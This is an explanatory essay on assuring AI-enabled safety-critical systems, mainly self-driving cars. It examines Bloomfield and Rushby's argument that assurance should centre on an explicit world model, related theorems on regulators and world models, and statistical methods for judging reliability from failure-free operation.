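# The role of explicit and formal models in assuring AI-enabled systems

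## What assurance is, and three things called a model

Assurance means justifying a claim that a system will not fail in specified harmful ways more often than a stated rate. For example, the claim for a nuclear shutdown system might be that it fails no more than once in a million demands. Engineers also assure aircraft flight controls, railway signals and medical devices. Failures in all these systems can kill people, so it is unacceptable to wait for failures to find out how often they happen.

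Machine learning has made assurance harder. A neural network that picks out pedestrians in a camera image learns its behaviour from examples, and its developers cannot point to a design decision that makes it right. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the Californian research institute SRI International, have argued for some years that the assurance of such systems should centre on an explicit model of the world in which they act. Judging that proposal requires knowing what they mean by "assurance" and "model", and "model" is the harder of the two to define.

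### Basic terms, and a car to try them on

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use "assurance" to mean the process of establishing grounds for confidence in a claim. They want this process to make the claim rational to believe and likely to survive later experience. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, uses the word for the grounds themselves. It also requires the system to achieve its intended outcomes, not only to avoid unacceptable risks. A drone that never took off could satisfy a claim about safety alone but would fail this requirement.

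A traffic example helps define the other terms. A self-driving car follows another car, both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The self-driving car has a forward-facing camera, and a neural network estimates the distance between the two cars from each image.

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Here it would be following so closely that the car could not stop if the one in front braked hard. This is a hazard even if nobody is ever harmed. Kapusta and colleagues distinguish the hazard from the mishap, which is the event that does the harm, and from the risk, which combines the mishap's severity and probability.

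A requirement is a condition the system must bring about in the world, such as the car not running into the car ahead. A specification defines precisely what the system, or a component of it, must do to achieve that. For instance, the controller must slow the car whenever the reported gap drops below 20 m. A system can meet its specification but not its requirement. If the reported gap is wrong, a controller that follows its specification perfectly can still hit the car ahead.

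Engineers also distinguish faults, errors and failures, which people often treat as the same thing in everyday speech. A failure occurs when a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. A fault, such as a design mistake or a broken part, causes an error, which is an incorrect value inside the system, and the error can lead to a failure. Suppose the training images for the camera network included hardly any low, flat trailers, and the network estimates that one is 30 m away when it is actually 15 m away. The gap in the training data is the fault, the stored value of 30 m is the error, and the failure occurs when the car does not brake in time. If a radar detects the discrepancy first, the system can still avoid the failure, which engineers call fault tolerance.

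*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses these terms in an eight-step outline of how engineers build critical systems. Engineers describe the environment, state the requirements, look for hazards, write safety requirements that constrain the design, and check that these deal with every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, verify that the specification and implementation meet the safety requirements, and assemble the justification into an assurance case. When they find new hazards along the way (a fire suppression system can itself fail), they return to an earlier step.

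According to the same paper, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents to the check on the safety requirements, and through it to earlier steps such as the description of the environment. The Boeing 737 MAX fits this sweeping claim, and Rushby describes the case on his web page at SRI International. Boeing had added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down in rare, extreme manoeuvres. It originally activated only when both the wing's angle to the airflow and the g-force were high. Boeing later dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could set MCAS off in routine flight. As far as Rushby could tell while the investigations were still under way, the software did exactly what its requirements specified. If that pattern is general, engineers' descriptions of the environment deserve at least as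 much scrutiny as their software.

### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a top-level claim about a system in a given environment. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings that can be true or false. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument consists of the reasons why the evidence supports the lowest claims and why those claims together establish the ones above them, up to the top-level claim.

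*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) works through a small piece of such an argument. A team wants to use random tests as evidence that some software is reliable, so it has to claim that the test process is sound. It offers three subclaims: the test oracle (the means of judging whether an outcome is correct) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that will run. All three could be true and the conclusion still false, because something else might have spoiled the tests. The step becomes deductive only when the team adds a side claim that nothing else threatens the process and supports that claim with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to meet this standard eventually, because doubts can go unnoticed in a step that is merely suggestive.

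They are equally strict about evidence. Say the team validated its oracle on the previous version of the software, and the oracle did well. Does that support the claim that it is sound for the new version? One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how probable the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how probable it would be if c were false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

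With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the measure is 0.8, which is strong support. But if the requirements have changed since the old version, the oracle would probably have done well on that version whether or not it can judge the new one. Both probabilities are then about 0.9, the measure is zero, and the evidence does not support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers to these judgements. The measure is useful because it makes people ask what they would have seen if the claim were false.

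A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Take the claim that the camera network's distance estimate is never off by more than 2 m, with a large set of test images as evidence. If every image shows a dry road, the evidence is not enough to support the claim (an undercutting defeater). If someone finds a driving log with an error of 15 m, the claim is false (a rebutting defeater). Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when its makers have dealt with every doubt they could identify and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This requires a deliberate search for defeaters, much like the search for hazards, but not certainty.

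### Three senses of "model"

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) urged engineers to make the model the focus of assurance, as did *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) called on developers to give up "model-centric evaluation" and assess whole systems. The 2025 paper does not contradict the earlier two, because it uses "model" in a different sense.

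The 2025 paper uses "model" in the usual machine learning sense, to mean the trained network itself, which is a very large set of numerical weights that turns inputs into outputs. "Learned component" is a safer name here because it avoids confusion with the other things called a model and reminds readers that the network is one part of a larger system.

In the two earlier papers, the model is a world model, a representation of the system's surroundings that can be used to calculate the effects of actions. A thermostat hardly needs an explicit world model, but a car in traffic does, because whether it can safely change lanes depends on where the other cars will be in three seconds.

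Engineers also build models to study a design, often before the system exists. Such a model is formal if it is a mathematical description precise enough for a computer to check proofs about it. *ACCESS* (2024), which presents a method for developing a system around an evolving assurance case, includes a formal model of the safety controller of an autonomous underwater vehicle, written in a language called RoboChart. The results of formal verification serve as evidence in the vehicle's assurance case. A model like this is for the engineers, and the vehicle need not carry it on board.

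The three senses of "model" overlap, and they differ mostly in who uses the model and when. For a simple control system, designers may write differential equations for the machine and its environment, derive a control law from them, and leave the equations out of the finished product. A self-driving car, however, has to construct much of its model while it drives. The same braking equation can therefore appear in both an engineer's proof and the car's software. A learned component can also contain a world model that nobody wrote down.

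### Local model and domain model, perception and action

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the world model into a local model, which holds the current state of the relevant objects around the system, and a domain model, which holds the rules by which those objects change. For a full self-driving car, the local model resembles an annotated map that shows the road layout, signs and signals, and lists the position, size, velocity, type and probable intention of each nearby object. The domain model covers matters such as acceleration, tyre friction and human reaction time. People may program the domain model, or the system may learn it.

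In the two-car example, the local model consists of three numbers: the speed of each car and the gap between them. The domain model consists of the physics of braking and some assumed values, namely that both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and that the follower reacts one second late. Once it starts braking, a car at speed v with deceleration a needs v²/2a to stop, so each car needs 400/16 = 25 m at 20 m/s. The follower travels another 20 m during its one-second delay, so it needs a gap of at least 20 m. The controller's specification takes its figure from this calculation. The camera network is the only learned component, and the rest is arithmetic that an engineer can check.

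Either part of the world model can be wrong while the other is right, and the cars can then collide even though the arithmetic is correct. If the network reports 30 m and the true gap is 15 m, the local model is wrong, the calculation gives a safe result, and the cars collide when the leader brakes hard. If the reported 30 m is correct but worn tyres limit the follower's braking to 5 m/s², the follower needs 40 m to stop after its one-second delay, and the safe gap rises to 35 m. The domain model still contains the old braking value, so the calculation again gives a safe result and the cars collide.

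This division goes with another, between perception and action. Perception builds and updates the local model from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Action uses the local and domain models to choose what to do, then operates the brakes, accelerator and steering. Perception in traffic is hard to do without machine learning. Action may use it too, but conventional software can often check a proposed action, provided the local model is right. To assess safety, Jha and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the model is accurate and whether the actions are safe given the model. They base their claim that the world model is central on this separation.

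Neither question can be answered for all conditions at once. Developers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. In that ODD, the two-car system would meet few pedestrians and no junctions, and the safety claim would cover only those conditions. The system must also recognise when it is leaving its ODD, and that ability needs assurance too. A claim about a component would mean little without stating its surroundings, because that is where the hazards are. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane.

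### Two perspectives on learned components

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on how much an assurance case should rely on a learned component such as the camera network. In the dependability perspective, learned components cannot be strongly assured and need other components around them that can be. In the trustworthiness perspective, careful training, analysis and testing can justify some confidence in the learned component itself. The labels come from Bloomfield and Rushby, who place their own work towards the dependability end, but they grant that both views have merit and that real systems fall along a spectrum between them.

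The case for the dependability view starts from how engineers assure conventional critical software. Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that such software needs, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the design works and how it can fail. They cannot understand a large neural network this well. Its developers arrive at the weights by experiment, and when the network does well on the training examples, they can hope, but have no strong guarantee, that it will do well on similar ones. On this view, it is therefore better to treat the network as a black box and guard it with a simpler component that checks proposed actions at run time and can override them.

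Winther and Fredriksen (2025) reach a similar position in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They argue that to make a network safe enough to carry a safety function, developers have to constrain it, and so give up some of the performance that made it attractive. They would let AI handle adaptive cruise control, for smooth driving, and leave collision avoidance to radar or lidar with simple rules. A mistake by the AI would then trigger the safety function needlessly, which is a nuisance but rarely a danger. They also propose keeping the car in its lane without AI by laying a cable in the road bed for the car's sensors to follow, which would be expensive because it means rebuilding the road.

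The best argument for the trustworthiness view is that a guard also has to perceive the world, and without machine learning it does so only crudely. It may brake for a harmless object, or brake hard and late where a better view of the road would have allowed a gentle correction. If some functions need learned perception, someone has to determine how trustworthy that perception is. Winther and Fredriksen describe one method, AMLAS, a six-stage process in which developers produce safety evidence and arguments for a machine-learning component while they build it. Aviation bodies are also working on rules. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September still listed them as a proposed amendment. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is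 drafting *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of development and assurance guidelines for airborne equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025 it was aiming to publish them in June 2026.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that work of this kind often underestimates both the possible harms and the confidence needed to rule them out. The objection is strongest when only the network can prevent a collision. This is the situation at the pure trustworthiness end of the spectrum, where the case relies fully on the reported distance because of the training data and test results. At the pure dependability end, the case assumes that the network might report anything, and relies on a radar and an emergency brake instead. Most workable designs probably lie in between. In these, the safety claim depends on the radar and brake, and the network only has to be right often enough to keep emergency stops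 rare.

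## The argument that assurance should centre on a world model

Jha and colleagues set out the argument in 2020, and Bloomfield and Rushby restated it in 2024. The two papers differ in emphasis but rely on the same four steps:

1. A system that acts effectively in some part of the world must have a model of that part.
2. In an autonomous system, perception builds the model, and the action functions use it to choose what to do.
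3. Conventional software can check whether a chosen action is safe, given the model.
4. So, once that check is in place, the safety of the system turns on the accuracy of the model.

In the two-car example, the camera network estimates the gap between the cars, and a checking program calculates whether the following car could still stop if the car in front braked hard. Engineers can verify this calculation by ordinary means. If the cars still collide without a hardware failure, the error lies in the world model, as it did with the misjudged trailer and the worn tyres, which is why step 4 follows.

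Jha and colleagues accept giving the checking program its own sensors for last-second emergency braking, but they think this fails as a general way to avoid step 4. If the program uses conventional software, it will have the crude perception and false alarms of simple guards, and if its picture of the road were as good as the network's, the car could have used that software for driving. If the program uses machine learning, developers again have to assure a learned component. Jha and colleagues therefore want the program to share the car's main model, or to build a second one from much the same sensors, and they want developers to focus on making that model accurate. By 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby were more willing to accept crude independent guards in the near term, with assured perception as the longer-term goal.

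Jha and colleagues require the model to be accurate only in the sense that it is a safe approximation. Every action that is safe in the model must also be safe in the world, but the model may rule out some actions that would have been safe. For example, if a network reports a 30 m gap as 25 m, the car brakes early, which is acceptable. But the approximation is safe only with respect to the dangers the model includes. If the model omits a lorry close behind, braking hard and early is safe in the model but may cause a rear-end collision.

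In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby leave world models aside and generalise step 3. They arrange systems by how much of the work AI does, from cars that use it only for perception to assistants that are little more than a language model. As AI's share grows, developers tend to aim for "safe AI", which means making the AI itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby instead want "safe use of AI", with checks outside the AI, though they admit that these checks will often need AI too. An outside check needs something to compare the AI's output with. For a generated program this can be a specification, and for a car in traffic it is a model of the road. The earlier argument therefore still applies to cars, drones and robots.

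### What the good regulator theorem proves

Step 1 is the most sweeping of the four. Bloomfield and Rushby call it the "single insight" from which the top-level structure of almost any system with AI follows. They support it by citing a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970) proved the theorem in a few paragraphs in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

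The theorem concerns a system, a regulator and a set of outcomes. The system is in some state s, the regulator takes some action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

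They prove that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action in the same state, so a mapping h from states to actions describes everything it does.

The proof is by contradiction. If the best regulator sometimes took an action that led to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that led to z₂ in the same state, it could shift a little probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which is impossible because the best regulator already minimises that entropy. So all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and a designer can keep one of them and drop the rest.

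Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". This is a weak sense of "model", since it includes things that nobody could use to predict anything. For example, a radio link could apply the follower's brakes exactly as hard as the leader's driver presses the pedal. The gap would never change, so the entropy would be zero, and the link would count as a model of the leader because the follower's braking is a function of the leader's. Entropy is also an odd measure of success, since it would be zero for a follower that crashed into the leader every time.

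John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, illustrates the first complaint with a regulator that simply outputs its input. He also notes that the proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system, whereas a real one must work from something like a camera image. When he repairs this, he finds that the best simple regulator behaves as if it had first worked out how probable each state was and then acted on those probabilities alone, though a large lookup table could behave the same way without working anything out. Conant and Ashby themselves concede that some equally good regulators are not models, such as one that picks at random between two actions with the same result, but they dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex".

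Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives information in two parts and must store something from the first until the second arrives. It decides optimally and stores as little as possible. The second part can pose so many different problems that any difference in what the first implied about the world might matter. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states. Driving is somewhat similar. A car may pass a cyclist, lose sight of them behind a van, and a moment later need to turn across the cycle lane. But no real car decides optimally or stores the bare minimum, so the theorem is better at explaining why a memory of the cyclist is useful than at proving that a given car has one.

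Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, do not require a regulator to be optimal. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable joint states, never leave it. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently when its sensor readings change. This model may be trivial. Even a doorstop qualifies, since an observer can attribute to it one unchanging belief that all is well. The beliefs attributed to a detective are more substantial because the detective's state of mind changes with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice, which they find in Conant and Ashby, that designers should always begin by building a model.

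Safety engineers know the set of acceptable states by other names. In the two-car example, it contains the combinations of speeds and gap from which the follower can still stop in time. Showing that the cars never leave this set amounts to a safety proof. The person doing the proof uses a model, but the car does not need to contain it.

### The internal model principle

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. They showed that if a controller for a linear system completely cancels a persistent disturbance, and keeps doing so when the machine's properties drift a little, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

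A cruise control, for example, might have to hold a car at 20 m/s on a hill that slows it by 0.5 m/s². If the controller adds 0.25 m/s² of acceleration for every metre per second of shortfall, the car settles at 18 m/s, because it takes a shortfall of 2 m/s to produce enough acceleration to offset the slope. If the controller also adds acceleration in proportion to a running total of the shortfall, that total grows until the shortfall is gone and then stays constant, as the slope does. The running total is the internal model, and it represents a constant slope.

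This is an actual structure inside the controller, which is more than Conant and Ashby establish. But it models a disturbance with a single number, so it contains far less than an annotated map of a junction. The principle also does not extend easily to nonlinear systems, such as a car at the limit of its tyres' grip. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives conditions under which engineers can build a nonlinear controller around an internal model, but it does not show that every working controller contains one.

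### Theorems about agents that generalise

Two papers from Google DeepMind examine what an agent must have learned if it copes with many environments or many goals. A self-driving car's task is closer to that than to a thermostat's single job in one room.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents whose environment changes. A causal model records which variables influence which, and how strongly, so it can be used to calculate the effect of intervening on any of them. The paper's theorem assumes a single decision with a known measure of success, variables with finitely many values, and a best decision that depends on the environment. The agent must also do nearly as well as possible after a wide range of changes, consisting of all mixtures of "local" changes, which alter a variable without regard to the values of the others. Shifting the objects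 in an image to the left is an example of a local change.

Given these assumptions, Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all such tasks one can reconstruct, from the agent's decisions alone, a causal model of everything that affects its success. The model is exact if the decisions are optimal, and if they fall slightly short, its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proof works by mixing changes to the environment in different proportions and finding the mixture at which the agent's best decision switches, which reveals the underlying probabilities. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions for the changed environments.

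However, the theorem excludes tasks in which the decision affects success by changing the environment. It can cover a network that estimates the distance to a trailer, since the estimate does not move the trailer, but not a car that brakes, since braking changes the gap.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, remove this restriction and consider changes of goal. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern what happens next stay fixed. The agent observes the state fully. It accepts goals made up of up to n subgoals in sequence, and for each goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem shows that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing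 actions) determines an estimate P̂ of this probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To extract the estimate, Richens and colleagues offer the agent a choice between two goals. For example, to estimate how often the car stops within 25 m on a certain surface, one goal could be for this to happen at most 30 times in 50 attempts, and the other for it to happen more than 30 times. A competent agent pursues the more likely goal, so varying the threshold and finding where the agent's choice switches gives an estimate of the probability. In their experiments, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the assumed competence.

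For an event with P = 0.5 and a faultless agent (δ = 0) that handles 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.14, which is still informative. Competence at long tasks therefore requires knowledge of how the world works, whatever the agent's design. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step, because even an optimal agent of that kind need not have learned the probabilities.

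The bound is loose for rare events, which is a problem for assurance. With P = 0.001, and the same 51 subgoals and δ = 0, the formula gives a bound of about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and treat the event as impossible. To bring the bound down to the event's own probability, the agent would have to handle goals with about 2,000 subgoals, or about two million for a one-in-a-million event. Richens and colleagues note that a less than perfect agent need not learn low-probability transitions, but these transitions matter most to somebody who has to show that a car almost never kills anyone.

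The theorem also covers only half of the world model, the domain model, because the probabilities it recovers are rules about how states change. It assumes that the agent observes the state fully, so it takes the local model as given. As its title indicates, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment. But Bloomfield and Rushby worry mainly that errors in perception will make the local model wrong, and a theorem about what competent agents must have learned cannot show that a particular network has located a particular trailer.

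### Brooks: the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected step 1 outright. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), as Richens and colleagues summarise it, he proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations. For example, a small cart might have two light sensors at the front, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. The cart turns towards a lamp, and turns again if somebody moves the lamp, without a map that could go out of date.

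Richens and colleagues accept that the success of agents trained without an explicit model has largely borne out Brooks's view, although they point to growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models. Their own theorem about next-step goals also allows for purely reactive machines.

The best reply is that sensors can show what is happening now, but not what would happen next if something changed. Suppose the follower is 15 m behind the leader and both cars are doing 20 m/s. Nothing is wrong yet, but if the leader brakes hard, the follower will no longer have room to stop by the time its sensors register the braking. A purely reactive car can still be safe if it follows the rule "slow down when the gap is below 20 m", but somebody had to calculate the 20 m from speeds, braking rates and a reaction delay.

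Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this, since they accept that a simple controller need not contain the equations behind its control law. Brooks can therefore be right about what the robot must contain, even though the people who assure it still need a model of the robot and its surroundings together. This reply preserves a weaker form of step 1, in which either the machine or its engineers must have a model.

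### From containing a model to having one that engineers can check

The weaker form is not enough for the rest of the argument, because step 3 needs a model that a checking program can read and none of the theorems provides one. Conant and Ashby allow for a model that "simply developed as the regulator was improved". The model in Richens and colleagues is information spread through a policy, and an outsider extracts it by posing many carefully chosen goals. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that implicit models may emerge in language models, but they still class these systems as model-free and regard implicit models as unpredictable. They want more than the theorems establish, so their argument needs further premises.

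One reason for an explicit model is the language of safety requirements. A program that enforces a requirement such as "don't hit a pedestrian" needs a model with pedestrians in it. Jha and colleagues concede that without such a program, the model could consist of whatever internal variables the network had learned, which would mean nothing to a human reader. The explicit model is therefore needed mainly for checking the car's behaviour, rather than for driving well.

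Another is that nothing less than such a check gives enough confidence. If tests of the whole car could establish a very low accident rate, or if engineers could understand the network well enough to predict its behaviour, nobody would need to read its model. This is the dependability perspective again, and someone who leans towards the trustworthiness perspective will dispute this claim.

The check must also affect how the car drives. An accurate list of nearby pedestrians improves safety only if the car uses it to decide how to drive, or if the checking program can override the car when the list shows danger.

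An explicit model can satisfy the first of these premises and still be poor. The Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had such a model. According to the timeline that Jha and colleagues reproduce from the accident investigation, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Because the model was explicit, though, investigators could establish how the software had classified her at each moment and see why it never predicted her path, an advantage that does not depend on the model's quality.

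### Driving networks with no separate local model

The argument is hard to apply to an end-to-end driving network, a single learned component that takes camera images and a route and outputs steering and speed commands or a short path for the car to follow. Bloomfield and Rushby sketch eight architectures for systems with AI, and every one has a local model between perception and action. An end-to-end network may have nothing there that an engineer can read. In the two-car example, there would then be no 30 m figure to compare with the true distance.

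Step 1 may still hold in its weak form despite this. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. But step 2 no longer describes the design, and the checking program in step 3 no longer has its input. The extraction method of Richens and colleagues does not supply that input. It requires an agent that accepts arbitrary sequences of goals, while a driving network accepts a route. It also recovers rules for how the world changes, not the current gap that the checking program needs.

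A developer could add a second perception system that builds an explicit model only for the checking program. The argument would still hold, except that safety would depend on the accuracy of the checker's model, and the driving network could be opaque. Some of the eight architectures would still work with an end-to-end network as the driver, because their guards do not depend on the driver's local model. But the earlier problem with independent sensors remains. A guard that uses conventional sensing is crude, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard one that uses learned sensing as unassured.

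Alternatively, the developer could train the driving network to output an estimate of the gap as well. If the estimate is used only by a guard that can override the network, it has to be accurate, but the steering need not depend on it. If engineers want to use the estimate to predict how the network will drive, they also have to show that the steering depends on it, which is much harder. In either case, the network learns both the estimate and the steering from the same training images. If those images included hardly any low, flat trailers, the network may well misjudge the gap and steer badly at the same moment, and the guard would not detect the error.

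The developer could also leave out an explicit on-board model and argue that the car as a whole is safe, based on its record on the road and in simulation. Bloomfield and Rushby would class this as an attempt at "safe AI" and expect little credible assurance from it. The simulator is itself a world model, but the developer uses it in the laboratory and the car drives without it. End-to-end networks therefore refute the claim that assurance must centre on the car's own model. Whether they also refute the broader claim that strong assurance needs an explicit model at run time depends on how much confidence testing alone can give. Jha and colleagues cite estimates that demonstrating acceptable safety through testing alone would take between hundreds of millions and tens of billions of miles.

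## What testing shows, and how knowledge of the design changes it

How much accident-free driving it takes to show that a car is safe depends on the failure rate the developer wants to claim.

### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour and its failures are independent of each other. Its chance of running for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). To claim with confidence C that the rate is below λ, a developer needs a failure-free run so long that a system with a rate of λ would have had at most a 1 − C chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C gives

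n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95% confidence, the run must last about three times the average interval between failures that the developer wants to claim, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻³ per hour takes about 3,000 hours, or four months on one machine. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours, which is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years with a thousand copies running continuously.

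The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from aviation. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the total operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a rate of roughly one failure in a billion hours.

Two 1993 papers argued that testing could not demonstrate such rates. Butler and Finelli called the task infeasible, and Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that a system can be worse than required and still good enough to pass any test its makers can feasibly run.

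American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated in 2016 that a developer would need 275 million miles of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse. Strigini (2021) converts this into 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 vehicles at 25 miles per hour. Such a test would show only that the car is as good as the average for all drivers, including drunk and tired ones.

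### Adding what engineers knew before the test

The formula treats a carefully designed shutdown system and a program written overnight the same if both have run for n hours without failing. If those hours are the only evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another n failure-free hours at only about 50–50. One way to get this figure is to assume beforehand that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of surviving m more hours after n failure-free hours is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about a half when m equals n.

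Engineers usually know more about a system than testing shows. They have inspected the design, followed a demanding process and perhaps proved some properties of the software. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. Its main input is θ, the engineers' prior confidence that the system has no faults that could cause the failures in question.

A fault-free system survives any number of hours. A faulty one that fails with probability p in each hour survives n hours with probability (1 − p)^n. Dividing the chance of surviving all n + m hours by the chance of surviving the first n gives the chance of surviving m more:

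[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Nobody knows p, so the method uses the value that makes the result lowest. This value lies between the extremes, because a fault with p close to 1 would have shown up even in a short test, and a fault with p close to 0 would hardly matter.

For θ = 0.95 and m = 10n, the worst case is a faulty system that fails about once every 4n hours. It has a 78% chance of passing the test, so passing lowers the probability that the system is faulty only from 5% to about 4%. If it is faulty, it has a 91% chance of failing in the next 10n hours. The overall chance of a failure in those hours is therefore about 3.6%, which leaves about a 96% chance of surviving them. This calculation is behind Bloomfield and Rushby's remark that, with 95% prior confidence, n good hours make another 10n likely.

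Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, derive the same expression. They also prove that a single value of p is enough, because no spread of values for the faulty case can give a lower result than the worst single value. Their examples agree with the formula, as does a table in Bishop and colleagues, which gives 0.93 as the prior required for 95% confidence in 10n further hours.

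The result depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence θ | Chance of surviving another n hours | Chance of surviving another 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.96 |
| 0.9 | at least 0.97 | at least 0.93 |
| 0.5 | at least 0.83 | at least 0.60 |
| 0.1 | at least 0.48 | at least 0.16 |

In the top row, the test raises the figure for 10n hours by only about one percentage point. Before the test, the system already had a 95% chance of being fault-free, and so at least a 95% chance of surviving for any length of time. The test adds more to confidence about the near future, and it protects against the possibility that the engineers were badly wrong.

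That does happen. Bishop and colleagues cite early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt about an analysis can raise the estimated risk. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at 10⁻⁷ per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 10⁻². The overall risk is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about 10⁻³, which is ten thousand times the figure in the analysis.

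The method is conservative only about the particular prediction it makes. For example, the seemingly pessimistic assumption that a faulty system would fail immediately implies, after a single successful test, that the system is certainly fault-free. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general version, in which the assessor can state how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges, and some tests may have failed. They also find that the most pessimistic assumption depends on the claim and the test results, so an assessor has to work it out again for each claim.

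### Extending confidence as a fleet grows

A tenfold extension of the test period still falls far short of 10⁹ hours. Bloomfield and Rushby propose bootstrapping, in which each period of safe service justifies the next. In the first year, only a few copies of a system are running, so its makers might need confidence for 10⁵ hours. With θ = 0.95, testing for 10⁴ hours is enough. After a year without failures, they have about 1.1 × 10⁵ failure-free hours, enough to justify another 1.1 million. Five such stages would bring the total to more than a billion hours. The 4% chance of failure does not accumulate from one stage to the next, because the initial 95% lower bound applies to the system's whole life.

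Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this is how aircraft certification works in practice, although regulators do not describe it this way. The main guidelines for aircraft software set 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels they compare. On their account, meeting more objectives justifies more confidence that the software is fault-free. Perhaps a thousand test flights then support the first six months of service by a small fleet.

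A growing fleet reaches the limit of the operation its record justifies sooner than a fixed one. Bishop and colleagues calculate the effect for a factory that adds vehicles at a constant rate, so that the fleet's total operation increases with the square of the time since production began. If past operation justifies k times as much further operation, the fleet reaches that limit after another (√(k + 1) − 1) times the period so far. For k = 10, a year of safe operation covers ten more years for a fixed fleet, but only about 2.3 for the growing one. Doubling the factory's output shortens the period further, so a cautious manufacturer might expand in stages.

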